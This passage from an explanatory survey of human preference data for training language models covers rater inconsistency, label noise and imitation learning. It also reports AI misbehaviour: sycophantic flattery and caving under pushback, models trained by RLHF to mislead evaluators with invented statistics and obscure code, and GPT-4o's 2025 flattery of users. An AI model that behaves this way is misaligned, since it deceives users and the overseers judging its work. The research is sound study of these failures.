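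1. Repeat some items after a delay. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest making 5 to 8% of each rater's items repeats, in a later session if possible and otherwise with at least 20 other items in between. This can expose non-attitudes and careless raters, but it can't tell them apart from constructed preferences. Nor can it separate either from learning. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled techniques of social influence before and after a long round of similar work. Their agreement with their own earlier labels averaged only 0.44, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, but some may have changed their answers because they had improved.

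2. Reword some items without changing their substance. "Rate the harmfulness of this prompt" and "How dangerous is this prompt?" make a fair pair. "Is this response accurate?" and "Is this response accurate and complete?" do not, because the second adds a standard. A large difference points to a preference constructed from the wording. Someone who misunderstands both versions in the same way will pass. It is cheaper to give each version to different raters, but then differences between the raters get mixed in with the effect of the wording.

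3. Swap the order of the two answers. This exposes raters who favour a position on the screen. It misses every shortcut that has nothing to do with position. It is best to keep some repeats in their original order, because otherwise a changed choice could be due to either the delay or the swap.

4. Test whether groups understand the question in the same way. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean comforting. Both can answer with perfect consistency, so the other three checks miss the problem. A *differential item functioning* analysis compares people from different groups who answer similarly overall and looks for items on which they still diverge. The statistics alone may not show whether the groups read the word differently or want different things, so Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend interviewing 10 to 20 raters.

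Raters can give stable answers and still interpret the question differently from one another. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar pairs of model responses were. When they later saw a pair again in reverse order, no rating moved by more than one point on a five-point scale. Yet agreement between raters about similarity of meaning was only 0.33, on an agreement scale like the one described earlier, possibly because each person had a fixed but different idea of what counts as the same meaning.

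Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items adds only $250 to a $5,000 job, while a full programme with group comparisons and interviews raises the cost by at least half. But they say that judging an individual's consistency takes 15 to 20 repeats, which at a 5% rate means 300 to 400 items per person. Raters for Community Alignment averaged about 65 comparisons each, which would yield about three repeats at that rate. Even 20 repeats give only a rough estimate, since a rater who makes the same choice 80% of the time will usually score between 60% and 95%. With a large crowd, repeats are therefore more useful for finding unreliable kinds of question than unreliable people.

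### Weak preferences and easy comparisons

A person whose answer varies may still have a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing A over B in 75% of contexts can reflect a weak preference worth training on. The Bradley-Terry model represents this preference by giving A a score 1.10 points above B's.

It is hard to tell from a repeat check whether raters' answers express stable preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

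Leaving aside the option of calling the answers equal, we would see 68% agreement between two occasions if everyone picked their usual answer 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). We would also see it if 36% of choices were completely firm and the other 64% were coin flips (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5). Asking a third time would not separate these explanations, because both predict that 52% of choices would be the same on all three occasions.

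A study with many more repeats supports the explanation that people's preferences are weak, at least for one kind of question. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. They presented the same six cases in each of ten sessions over two weeks, shuffling the layout. In the larger of two experiments, 52 people gave enough answers to analyse. These people picked the patient they usually chose at least 99% of the time in the easy cases and 86 to 88% of the time in the three controversial ones.

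People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, 13.7 seconds on average against 9.1 in one case, so haste does not seem to explain the changes. They also changed their answers most often when their other choices implied that they gave the two patients similar priority. One would expect both patterns from people with real preferences facing a close decision.

The results also support a second defence of ordinary practice, that many comparisons are easy and people answer them reliably. This holds when one answer is plainly better, but less so on political or moral questions, where a developer most needs to know what people value. Kidney patients described by five facts are also easier to compare than two long chatbot answers. Neither defence applies to people who have no view, or to choices that depend on wording or position, which a model should not learn.

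### Inconsistency in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that filtering out inconsistent raters changes what a dataset records about harm. Their evidence comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. According to the abstract of *Position*, filtering reverses the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts and shifts mean ratings by more than 13 points. Both figures need careful interpretation, partly because they depend on how "inconsistent" is defined.

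PluriHarms has no repeated items, so Ghafouri and colleagues used an indirect measure. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm, and the researchers kept the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater and each theme with at least five prompts, they calculated

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of that rater's scores}}$$

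where the random sets have as many prompts as the theme. They interpret a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences, because the rater's scores within the theme vary as much as scores for unrelated prompts.

But a good rater can also have a ratio near 1. Suppose someone gives five privacy prompts scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and random sets of their scores are equally spread out. Those scores are sensible if the prompts range from finding a shop's address to stalking a former partner, and Li and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts that range from benign to clearly harmful. By this measure, a rater who reacts only to the topic and gives every privacy prompt a 70 would appear more consistent than one who reads each prompt closely.

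The more consistent half of the raters gave ratings 13.19 points higher on average than the less consistent half. If the halves are the same size, removing the less consistent one would raise the overall mean by about 6.6 points.

The 18.6% figure is also doubtful. In the simulation in the paper's appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote on whether the score was above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it on 11 (7%). Only adding the two together gives a figure close to 18.6%. Li and colleagues also aimed to put 64% of the prompts near the middle of the harm range, where a small shift can flip a verdict, so a smaller share of verdicts would probably flip in an ordinary dataset.

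The same paper has more direct evidence that wording matters. Each person scored three pairs of prompts, and the researchers considered the two prompts in each pair equivalent. In 71% of cases the two scores were within 15 points of each other, but in 17% they were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

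With only three pairs, a lot depends on whether the two versions in each pair really are equivalent, and one researcher made that judgment. One pair looks doubtful by the paper's own standard. Its first version asks how a security researcher would find an app's weaknesses "without exploiting them", while the second omits that condition and asks for detailed steps.

The paper's broader counts are weaker evidence. For PRISM, it counts two scores from the same person as inconsistent if they differ by at least 15 points and the prompts are similar. The main text reports 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 (20%), but a robustness check with the same similarity threshold reports 24,138 out of 43,933 (55%). Of the 135 inconsistent pairs with identical prompts, only 65 had identical replies. In the other 70, raters gave different scores to different replies, which is what they are supposed to do.

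### Choice blindness in people and model judges

People can also fail to notice when somebody changes their answer. In a *choice blindness* experiment, a researcher secretly swaps what a person chose and asks them to explain the choice. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people each compare 20 pairs of chatbot answers from HH. After four of each person's choices, Wu presented the rejected answer as the one they had selected and asked for their reasons. Participants pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed.

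The swap came after people had chosen, when they could no longer see the other answer, so it tested how well they remembered and monitored their choice. The result does not mean that 91% of the choices were arbitrary. In 69 cases the explanation fitted the answer they had originally picked, in 42 it fitted the swapped answer, and in 71 it was too vague to match either. One participant chose an account of why people associate Lucifer with the planet Venus, then praised the swapped answer for "specific and accurate information" that the chosen one lacked.

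A rating platform would have recorded the original choices, which may have been good. The experiment gives more reason to distrust written explanations, like those OpenAI collected in its public consultation, than the choices themselves, because people can give convincing reasons for a choice they never made.

Replacing people with language models does not remove the problem. Wu had fifteen models choose between two answers and give reasons, then calmly told each one that it had preferred the other answer. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4 to 33% of the time. The models could still read their earlier reasons, which made the claim easy to recognize as false. When Wu had them first answer with only a letter and no reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, though six models still almost always caught the error.

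Mild disagreement had a much larger effect. Wu correctly stated the model's choice but added that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. Among the thirteen models with valid results, the median model gave in 91% of the time. These included older and smaller models such as GPT-4o-mini, so current judges may do better. Developers can avoid this pressure by keeping anyone's opinion of the answers out of the judge's prompt.

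### What label errors do to a reward model

The damage from unreliable labels depends on whether the errors are random. Suppose that 80% of raters truly prefer A to B, but 30% of the labels are coin flips. The share of labels for A is then

$$0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.71$$

In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that A is preferred. The gap should be ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, but the reward model learns ln(0.71/0.29), or 0.90. A still gets the higher score. Collecting more labels gives a more precise estimate of the 71% but does not recover the 80%. A developer who knew the share of coin flips could calculate the 80%, since (0.71 − 0.15)/0.7 = 0.8.

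Random answers shrink the gap most for the strongest preferences. With the same 30% of answers decided by coin flip, a 99% preference appears as 84%, and its gap falls by about 63%, from 4.60 to 1.68. The gap for a 55% preference falls by only about 30%.

Wu measured the effect on real reward models by reversing a share of the labels in HH. A coin flip is right half the time, so replacing 30% of labels with coin flips is equivalent to reversing 15%. The average gap between chosen and rejected answers halved at 16% reversals in a model with 86 million parameters and at 33% in one with two billion. Larger models may tolerate more reversals, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Wu's human participants matched the original labels only 56% of the time, so the labels contained errors or disagreements before any were reversed.

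Accuracy, the usual test of a reward model, barely reflects this damage. It measures how often the preferred answer gets the higher score, however small the gap, and reversing 10% of the labels lowered it by less than one percentage point. With half the labels reversed, using the smaller reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers worked no better than picking at random, even though the scores of the selected answers kept rising as the number of options increased.

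Errors that consistently favour one answer are worse than random errors. Suppose that 60% of raters truly prefer A, but 30% of the labels come from people who always click on the left-hand answer, and the website always puts B on the left. A then receives only 42% of the labels (0.7 × 0.6), and B wins. Collecting more data this way only makes the reward model more certain that B is better. Any true majority for A below about 71% would be reversed. Randomising the positions makes these labels favour each answer equally often, which is a good reason to always do it.

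Biases that all raters share are harder to find. *LLMAdBench* (2026), on advertising in chatbot answers, split its human judgements into random halves and compared the results. Reliability was about 0.97 out of 1, so random errors largely cancelled out across the group. But a shared bias would appear in both halves, so this test would not detect it.

### What is lost by removing inconsistent raters

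As with screening tests, removing people who fail on easy items does little harm, but stricter filtering can change whose values the data record. In PluriHarms, the more consistent raters also gave harsher ratings, so keeping only them would produce a model that judges more harshly. Nobody has shown that the harsher ratings are more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether such filtering improves a reward model. They also found that demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent, so developers can't avoid the problem by recruiting raters with particular traits.

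Removing uncertain judgements leaves a gap in the data. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* dropped the "slightly better" choices after seeing how often they changed, which cut the number of preferences from 673 to 291. Its reward model predicted 72.8% of the remaining choices, but this does not show how well it predicts close choices.

Filtering for consistency can also favour the wrong raters. Someone who always picks the longer answer will pass a repeat check, while someone who thinks hard about a difficult case may change their mind.

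A developer can keep the labels and record how each rater and item did on the checks. Whoever trains the reward model can then give unstable labels less weight and see what difference it makes. Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest letting raters say they can't judge an item. If many do, the item may need clearer wording. If the wording is already clear, the developer could ask more people, and a split or hesitant result would then be a finding about what people think.

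## Finding what raters reward by mistake

Raters can be consistent, agree with one another and still choose an answer for a bad reason. They tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, sound certain, are long or look well organised, and they can't penalise errors they don't notice.

Each of these features is sometimes a real merit, so raters' choices can show that they prefer answers with a feature but not why. To learn whether raters reward the feature itself, a developer has to vary it while keeping the content the same, or check their choices on questions with known answers.

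| What raters reward | Why | Sign in the data | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | It is pleasant, and a rater who shares the belief thinks the answer is correct | Chosen answers match the user's stated view more often than rejected ones | Show the same two answers with the user's opinion reversed |
| Certainty | A sure tone suggests knowledge | Raters report fewer errors in assertive answers than specialists find | Reword an answer to sound cautious or assertive without changing its claims |
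| Length | It looks like effort | Chosen answers are longer even when both are equally accurate | Pad an answer with sentences that add nothing |
| Format | Lists and headings look organised and are easy to skim | Chosen answers have more of them, whatever the topic | Present the same text as paragraphs and as a list |
| Convincing errors | The rater lacks the time or knowledge to check | Approval rises faster than accuracy on questions with known answers | Plant errors and count how many raters miss |

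### Agreement with the user

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, for instance by accepting a mistaken belief or praising weak work. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The assistants gave more positive feedback on a poem, an argument or a maths solution when the user said they liked it or had written it. When the user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

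To see whether raters had encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as how truthful or assertive they were, and fitted a regression to predict people's choices from those features. It predicted 71.3% of new choices correctly, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But people also tended to prefer truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

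*ELEPHANT* (2025) compared chosen and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice, most of them from PRISM. The chosen answers offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language. This preference may not be a mistake, since someone asking for advice about a break-up can reasonably want some warmth. The chosen answers were no more likely than the rejected ones to accept a question's *framing*, meaning the assumptions built into it. If models accept doubtful framings, they probably didn't learn to do so directly from these choices.

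Comparing models with people helps to interpret such scores. In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), GPT-4o scored answers from members of the public on the same measures as models' answers. Between 63 and 65% of the human answers accepted the asker's framing, while at most 19% were validating or indirect. A model that accepts the framing in 65% of its answers is therefore no more sycophantic on this measure than these people were. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identified five ways researchers measure sycophancy and criticised the field for not checking whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic.

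*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) uses a test that needs no judge. It takes 1,000 conflicts from a forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and presents each to a model twice, once from each side. A model that tells both people they were not in the wrong is siding with whoever is asking. The test catches this contradiction, but a model that blames everybody would pass.

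### How training amplifies a small bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how training can turn a small preference for agreement into a large change in behaviour. They analyse training that favours high-scoring answers while keeping the model close to its original form. In the ideal case, this training multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{\lambda r}$, where *r* is the answer's score and λ measures how strongly training favours high scores, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

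Take a simple case in which a user states a false belief, and every answer that agrees with it scores δ higher than every answer that corrects it. If *p* is the share of agreeing answers before training and *p*′ is the share afterwards, then

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times e^{\lambda\delta}$$

An advantage of six points means the agreeing answer wins 56% of otherwise even comparisons. In the Bradley-Terry model, this is a reward gap of ln(0.56/0.44), or 0.24. Suppose the model agrees with false beliefs 20% of the time before training. Training raises this share to 24% with λ at 1 and to 74% with λ at 10, although the raters' bias is the same in both cases.

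Real scores vary within each group of answers. Shapira and colleagues prove that under weak optimization pressure, the gap between the groups' average scores determines whether agreement rises or falls. Under strong pressure, a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high scores can make agreement rise even when the average gap would make it fall. They also show that training can't amplify agreement with a false belief if the model never agrees with it to begin with.

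The evidence from a commercial model is mixed. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured went down. But during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 gave biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often. The reward model also gave credit for other qualities, including truthfulness, so the answer that agreed with the user didn't always score highest.

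### Sycophancy before preference training

Sycophancy may also come from pretraining, before raters are involved. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of open models with seven or eight billion parameters, taken from the successive stages of pretraining, imitation of example answers and preference training. The pretrained models already leaned towards an answer when the question came with a claim that it was correct, and a claim from a professor moved them more than one from a stranger who was usually wrong.

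Models mostly began giving up answers under pressure after pretraining. The researchers challenged correct answers with the same "Are you sure?" reply that Sharma and colleagues used. The pretrained models they could test gave up no more than 20% of their correct answers at almost every level of certainty. The released models gave up more than half of the correct answers they were least sure of, and between 6% and 52% of those they were most sure of.

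This behaviour was already present after the imitation stage. In the Tülu 3 family, it was strongest at that point and preference training reduced it, but in the OLMo 2 family it grew at every stage. A developer who finds that a model gives in too easily should therefore check the example answers as well as the raters' choices. Researchers haven't settled which stage is most responsible, though. Yao and colleagues cite one study in which small pretrained models gave in about half the time, and another in which the behaviour grew mainly during preference training. Their own results cover single-letter answers from fairly small models, which may behave differently in longer conversations.

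They also found that the usual measure, how often a model changes its answer, can mislead. Suppose a model's correct answer leads a wrong one by 1 on the log-odds scale, and a user's suggestion takes away 2, so the model switches to the wrong answer. If training increases the lead to 5, the same suggestion still takes away 2 but no longer changes the answer. A falling rate of changed answers may therefore mean only that the model has become more confident in all its answers, including the wrong ones.

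### Certainty, length and format

Raters tend to trust text that sounds confident, just as people tend to trust a confident speaker. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave five models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or authoritatively. Paid raters then looked for errors, and the researchers checked a sample of the answers themselves. The raters reported factual errors in 7.1% of the cautious answers and 2.2% of the assertive ones, but in their sample the researchers found them in 12.5% of the cautious answers and 24.6% of the assertive ones.

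These percentages imply only about 6 errors in 48 cautious answers and 14 in 57 assertive ones, so assertive answers may not contain more errors. Cautious answers were also shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to be chance, and means raters missed most of the factual errors in assertive answers.

Overall quality ratings rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68). Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same rated quality. Because the models also differed in many other ways, Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness more than quality.

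The same raters preferred longer answers up to the point where the text began to repeat itself. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) offers a clue to whether people reward the length or the extra content. In the study, 94 people rated pairs of answers to 100 PRISM prompts, with some reading the answers and others hearing a synthetic voice speak them. Both groups rated longer answers higher, but the effect was about 40% larger for readers. The words were identical, so their content cannot explain the difference. Readers can see at a glance that an answer is long, without having to sit through it as listeners do.

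The difference in the effect of length only just reached statistical significance. Readers and listeners preferred the same answer in only 53 of the 100 pairs, which is close to chance and suggests that presentation matters more broadly, although some of those pairs were probably near ties. Format could have a similar influence on written answers, and it was one of the most common causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. A developer can treat disagreement about lists as a matter of taste, but lists distort the ratings when they make raters think that the content is more accurate.

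### Errors that raters cannot see

A rater who doesn't know the truth has to judge how convincing an answer is. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and compared answers that supported them with answers that corrected them. Claude 2's reward model scored a persuasive false answer above a brief correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time. People also chose the truth less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They could not look anything up, and some found the false argument better. Flattery can't explain their mistakes, because they had not stated the false beliefs themselves.

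Training a model on such judgements can make its errors harder to find. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct and ten minutes to judge each program. The table shows how often they approved incorrect work before and after RLHF.

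| What the training rewarded | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that a reward model trained on public votes scored highly | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Answers that a reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments scored highly | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs that passed the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the models became hardly any more accurate. In the second row's experiment, people misjudged 58.5% of the answers after training, which is worse than chance. The trained models backed wrong answers with invented statistics and consistent arguments. Their programs became harder to read, and wrong ones could pass all the tests the evaluators wrote.

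The time limit matters a great deal. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. But giving more time to the raters who supply the training data may not be enough. The judgements behind the second row came from people with no time limit, and training on them still produced misleading arguments.

The programming experiment is less direct evidence about human feedback, because no rater supplied the reward. Wen and colleagues based it on the two easiest tests, to imitate evaluators who had written only a couple of simple tests per program in a pilot study. When they rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their incorrect programs misled people far less often. This suggests the problem was what the reward measured.

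### Feedback from people who use the product

Developers also learn from users' reactions. A paid rater follows instructions, usually compares two answers and has no stake in either. A user judges an answer to their own question, so they know more about what they need, but they may mind being told they are wrong more than a rater would.

The behaviour a developer selects for depends on which reaction it records. On Chatbot Arena, the source of the public votes in Wen and colleagues' experiment, people enter a prompt, see answers from two models and vote for one. Voters may spend only a minute, which favours answers that impress quickly. They also tend to vote against refusals, which an audit of the dataset can reveal. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to a single answer, so it depends on what the user expected, and users who press neither button aren't counted. Continued use favours whatever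 brings people back, which could be good advice or flattery, and someone whose problem is solved may not return.

People can give all these reactions before they know whether the answer was good. Suppose 1,000 people each ask about a business plan and receive an encouraging answer, and 50 of them press thumbs-up. A month later 300 of the plans fail, but none of those people return to the conversation to press thumbs-down. The record still shows 50 positive reactions and no negative ones.

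In April 2025 this kind of signal contributed to a public failure at OpenAI. VentureBeat (2025) reported that after an update, GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, began to praise virtually any idea and even supported delusions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributed the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gave more detail.

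According to the second account, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Neither account gives a measurement of how much the thumbs-based reward contributed.

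The new model's results on OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, though their concerns were mostly about tone and style. OpenAI released the model despite the testers' impressions because users in the trial had responded well.

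That trial was a weak check on a model trained to please users, since it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage. If people reward flattery in training, they will probably reward it in the trial too. A developer needs at least one test whose result doesn't depend on whether people liked the answer.

OpenAI finished the release on 25 April. It changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and started to restore the previous version of the model the next day. It promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to testers' impressions and let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good.

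### Correcting for length and agreement

A developer can correct for length by adding it to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$\ln\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = r(A) - r(B) + \gamma(\ell_A - \ell_B)$$

Here ℓ is the length of an answer and γ is the advantage that raters give to extra length. Suppose γ is 0.3 per hundred words, and A is 200 words longer than B but no better. Raters will prefer A about 65% of the time. The length term accounts for the whole advantage, so the two answers get the same score *r*, and further training uses only *r*.

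The correction works if some pairs differ in length but not in substance. If longer answers in the data are nearly always more thorough, the formula can't separate length from thoroughness, and it may remove the reward for thoroughness. Sharma and colleagues had a similar problem with agreement. Their regression had one feature for matching beliefs the user stated and another for matching beliefs the user implied, but the features overlapped so much that Sharma and colleagues reported only the combined effect. Giving raters only answers of similar length makes the correction unnecessary, but then the data don't show how long an answer should be.

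Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops sycophancy from rising during training. In the simple case above, subtracting 0.24 from the score of each agreeing answer would be enough. The model would still agree with false beliefs 20% of the time, as it did at the start. The developer also has to know which of the users' beliefs are false, because a penalty on all agreement would also penalize agreeing with users who are right.

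It takes less work to add a request for truthful answers to the conversation before the reward model scores it, as Sharma and colleagues did with Claude 2's reward model. To test this, they had a model prompted to be sycophantic write 4,096 answers to each misconception, then used the reward model to select one. The request helped somewhat. Without it, the selected answer supported the user's belief for about 75% of the hardest misconceptions, compared with 25% for an ideal judge that always prefers the truth. The request can't help when the reward model can't distinguish true answers from false ones.

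### Helping raters find errors

Hiring raters with more expertise can help catch hidden errors, but expertise isn't enough when time is short. In Hosking and colleagues' study, the researchers found factual errors in 20.3% of ordinary answers, while paid raters had found them in 4.3%. In Wen and colleagues' study, the people judging programs all had experience with Python and could run the code, but they still approved nearly half of the incorrect programs the model wrote after RLHF. Specialists may also like being agreed with as much as anyone else does.

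A rubric, a list of specific questions about each answer, directs raters' attention to things they might otherwise ignore. When Hosking and colleagues asked people for an overall score without a checklist, factual errors had little effect on the score. When people first checked for ten kinds of error, their overall scores reflected almost all ten more closely.

But the raters who found only 4.3% were already using a checklist and had been instructed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. A rubric reminds people to check but doesn't give them the knowledge or patience to do it. It also doesn't stop a general impression from affecting specific judgements. When Hosking and colleagues showed raters an answer to a different prompt, the raters marked it down for factual errors as well as irrelevance, although the mismatch had no bearing on whether its facts were right.

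A language model can also assist raters by criticising an answer, breaking a task into parts or writing tests for a program. Wen and colleagues recommend more research on such help, but warn that few studies have tried it on subtle, misleading errors. A developer can test it by planting such errors and comparing how well raters judge answers with and without the assistant. The test should include correct answers too, because an assistant that objects to every answer would catch every planted error. An assistant trained on the same kind of data as the model it checks may still let some errors through, since the two could miss the same things.

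### Waiting for the consequences

People can also give feedback after they have seen how things turned out. A user who reported whether the business plan worked would give more informative feedback than one who reacted to the encouragement. Wen and colleagues' result with true correctness supports this, though it relied on answer keys and complete sets of tests, which most advice lacks.

After the GPT-4o failure, OpenAI planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should reduce the reward for answers that people soon regret. It helps less with errors they never discover, and a person can remain satisfied with a flattering assistant for years. Delayed feedback is also harder to trace to a particular answer, because a plan can fail for reasons unrelated to the advice. Someone who asks whether to forgive a friend may never learn how the other choice would have turned out,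 and even a good outcome wouldn't prove that the advice was right.

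## Inferring values from what people do

A developer can record what people do when they have something at stake, instead of asking them to judge answers. A daily commuter has to live with a bad route, so their choice of road can reveal things that a rating would not. A learning system can use this record to learn to do what the person did in each situation, or it can infer the person's goal and work out its own way to reach it.

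If a taxi driver always crosses the river by the same bridge and that bridge closes, a system that copied the driver has no example to follow, but one that inferred how the driver weighs time, distance and awkward turns can plan another route. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, add that developers often want a system to learn people's goals when it has to outperform them or when its aims have to be open to inspection. But the system must assume something about how people turn goals into actions, and a wrong assumption can lead it to infer the opposite of what they want.

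### Why copies drift

The simplest way to copy an expert is *behavioural cloning*. The learner receives a list of situations with the expert's action in each, and trains to predict the action. The method can fail once the learner starts to act, because the learner's own actions then determine which situations it meets. A small steering error takes a car closer to the kerb than the expert ever drove. The learner has no examples from there, so it is more likely to make another error.

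Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that these errors compound, and that the possible extra cost grows with the square of the length of the task. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the bound as roughly

$$\text{extra cost} \leq \min\{H, \varepsilon H^2\}$$

where *H* is the number of steps, each costing at most one unit, and ε is how often the learner errs in situations that the expert met. If ε is 0.001 and *H* is 100, the learner makes about one mistake in every ten runs. If it recovers at once, each mistake costs one unit and the average extra cost is 0.1 per run (0.001 × 100). If the mistakes all come at the first step and the learner never gets back on track, each one costs 100 units and the average is 10 (0.001 × 100²).

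One remedy is to let the learner act and have the expert mark what they would have done in each situation it reaches. The learner then gets examples of how to recover. This takes much more of the expert's time, and it helps only if recovery is possible.

Later theory suggests that drift is less inevitable than the bound implies. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is usually used to train language models. It penalises the learner more the less probability it gave to the expert's action. Suppose the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and the learner uses one rule at every step and can represent the expert's rule. The bound on extra cost then grows only in proportion to the length of the task, so a task twice as long needs twice as many demonstrations for the same guarantee instead of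 four times as many. When the researchers cloned experts on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the copies did not lose a larger share of the reward on longer tasks.

People rarely meet the first condition, since they act differently on different days. Foster and colleagues proved that quadratic growth is sometimes unavoidable for experts like this. People also make mistakes. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) models a learner that sees only a noisy version of a good expert, and shows that training on the learner's own outputs with the expert's feedback can then work better than plain copying. This helps explain why language models often learn better that way.

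Even a system that never drifts from the demonstrator's behavior can't separate what the demonstrator was trying to do from incidental details of how they did it. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), on language models that operate websites, notes that standard behavioral cloning weights every token of a response equally, whether it belongs to the action or to filler in the reasoning.

### From choices to a reward

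*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), its originators wanted both to model how people and animals learn and to give machines a reward to pursue. They expected the reward to be a much more compact description than the behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000) found in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* that many rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything always fits, because no action is then better than any other. They suggested choosing the reward that best distinguishes the observed behaviour from its alternatives.

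In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) introduced what became a standard method and tested it on taxi drivers. They used GPS traces to record the routes that 25 drivers chose around Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They then described each possible route through a network of over 300,000 road segments as a list of 22 counts, such as miles on interstates and number of hard left turns.

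The next step was an assumption about how drivers choose. The probability of a route ζ is

$$P(\zeta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}}{Z}$$

where *f* is the route's list of counts, θ holds a weight for each count, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the noisily rational model from earlier, with whole routes as the options, so an extra point of reward makes a route about 2.7 times as likely.

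Finally, they fitted the weights. If drivers make one hard left turn per trip on average and the current weights predict two, the procedure lowers the reward for hard left turns. It continues until the predicted and observed averages match for every count. Abbeel and Ng had earlier used this kind of matching in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If the drivers' own standard is a weighted sum of the counts, matching ensures that the learner does as well as the drivers by that standard, even if the learner never identifies it.

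Ziebart and colleagues fitted the model on a fifth of the usable trips and tested it on the other 7,403. The model's most probable route shared 79% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72% for a model that always predicted the fastest route. Other methods of inferring the reward scored between 75 and 78%, so most of the gain came from inferring the drivers' trade-offs rather than from the choice of method.

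The weights predict routes well but don't show why drivers choose them. The researchers assumed that drivers balance time, safety, stress, fuel and other factors, but the counts describe only roads and turns. A large penalty on hard left turns could reflect danger, delay or habit. The reason hardly matters for a navigation app, but it matters a great deal for a system that is supposed to help people get what they value.

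### One record, two explanations

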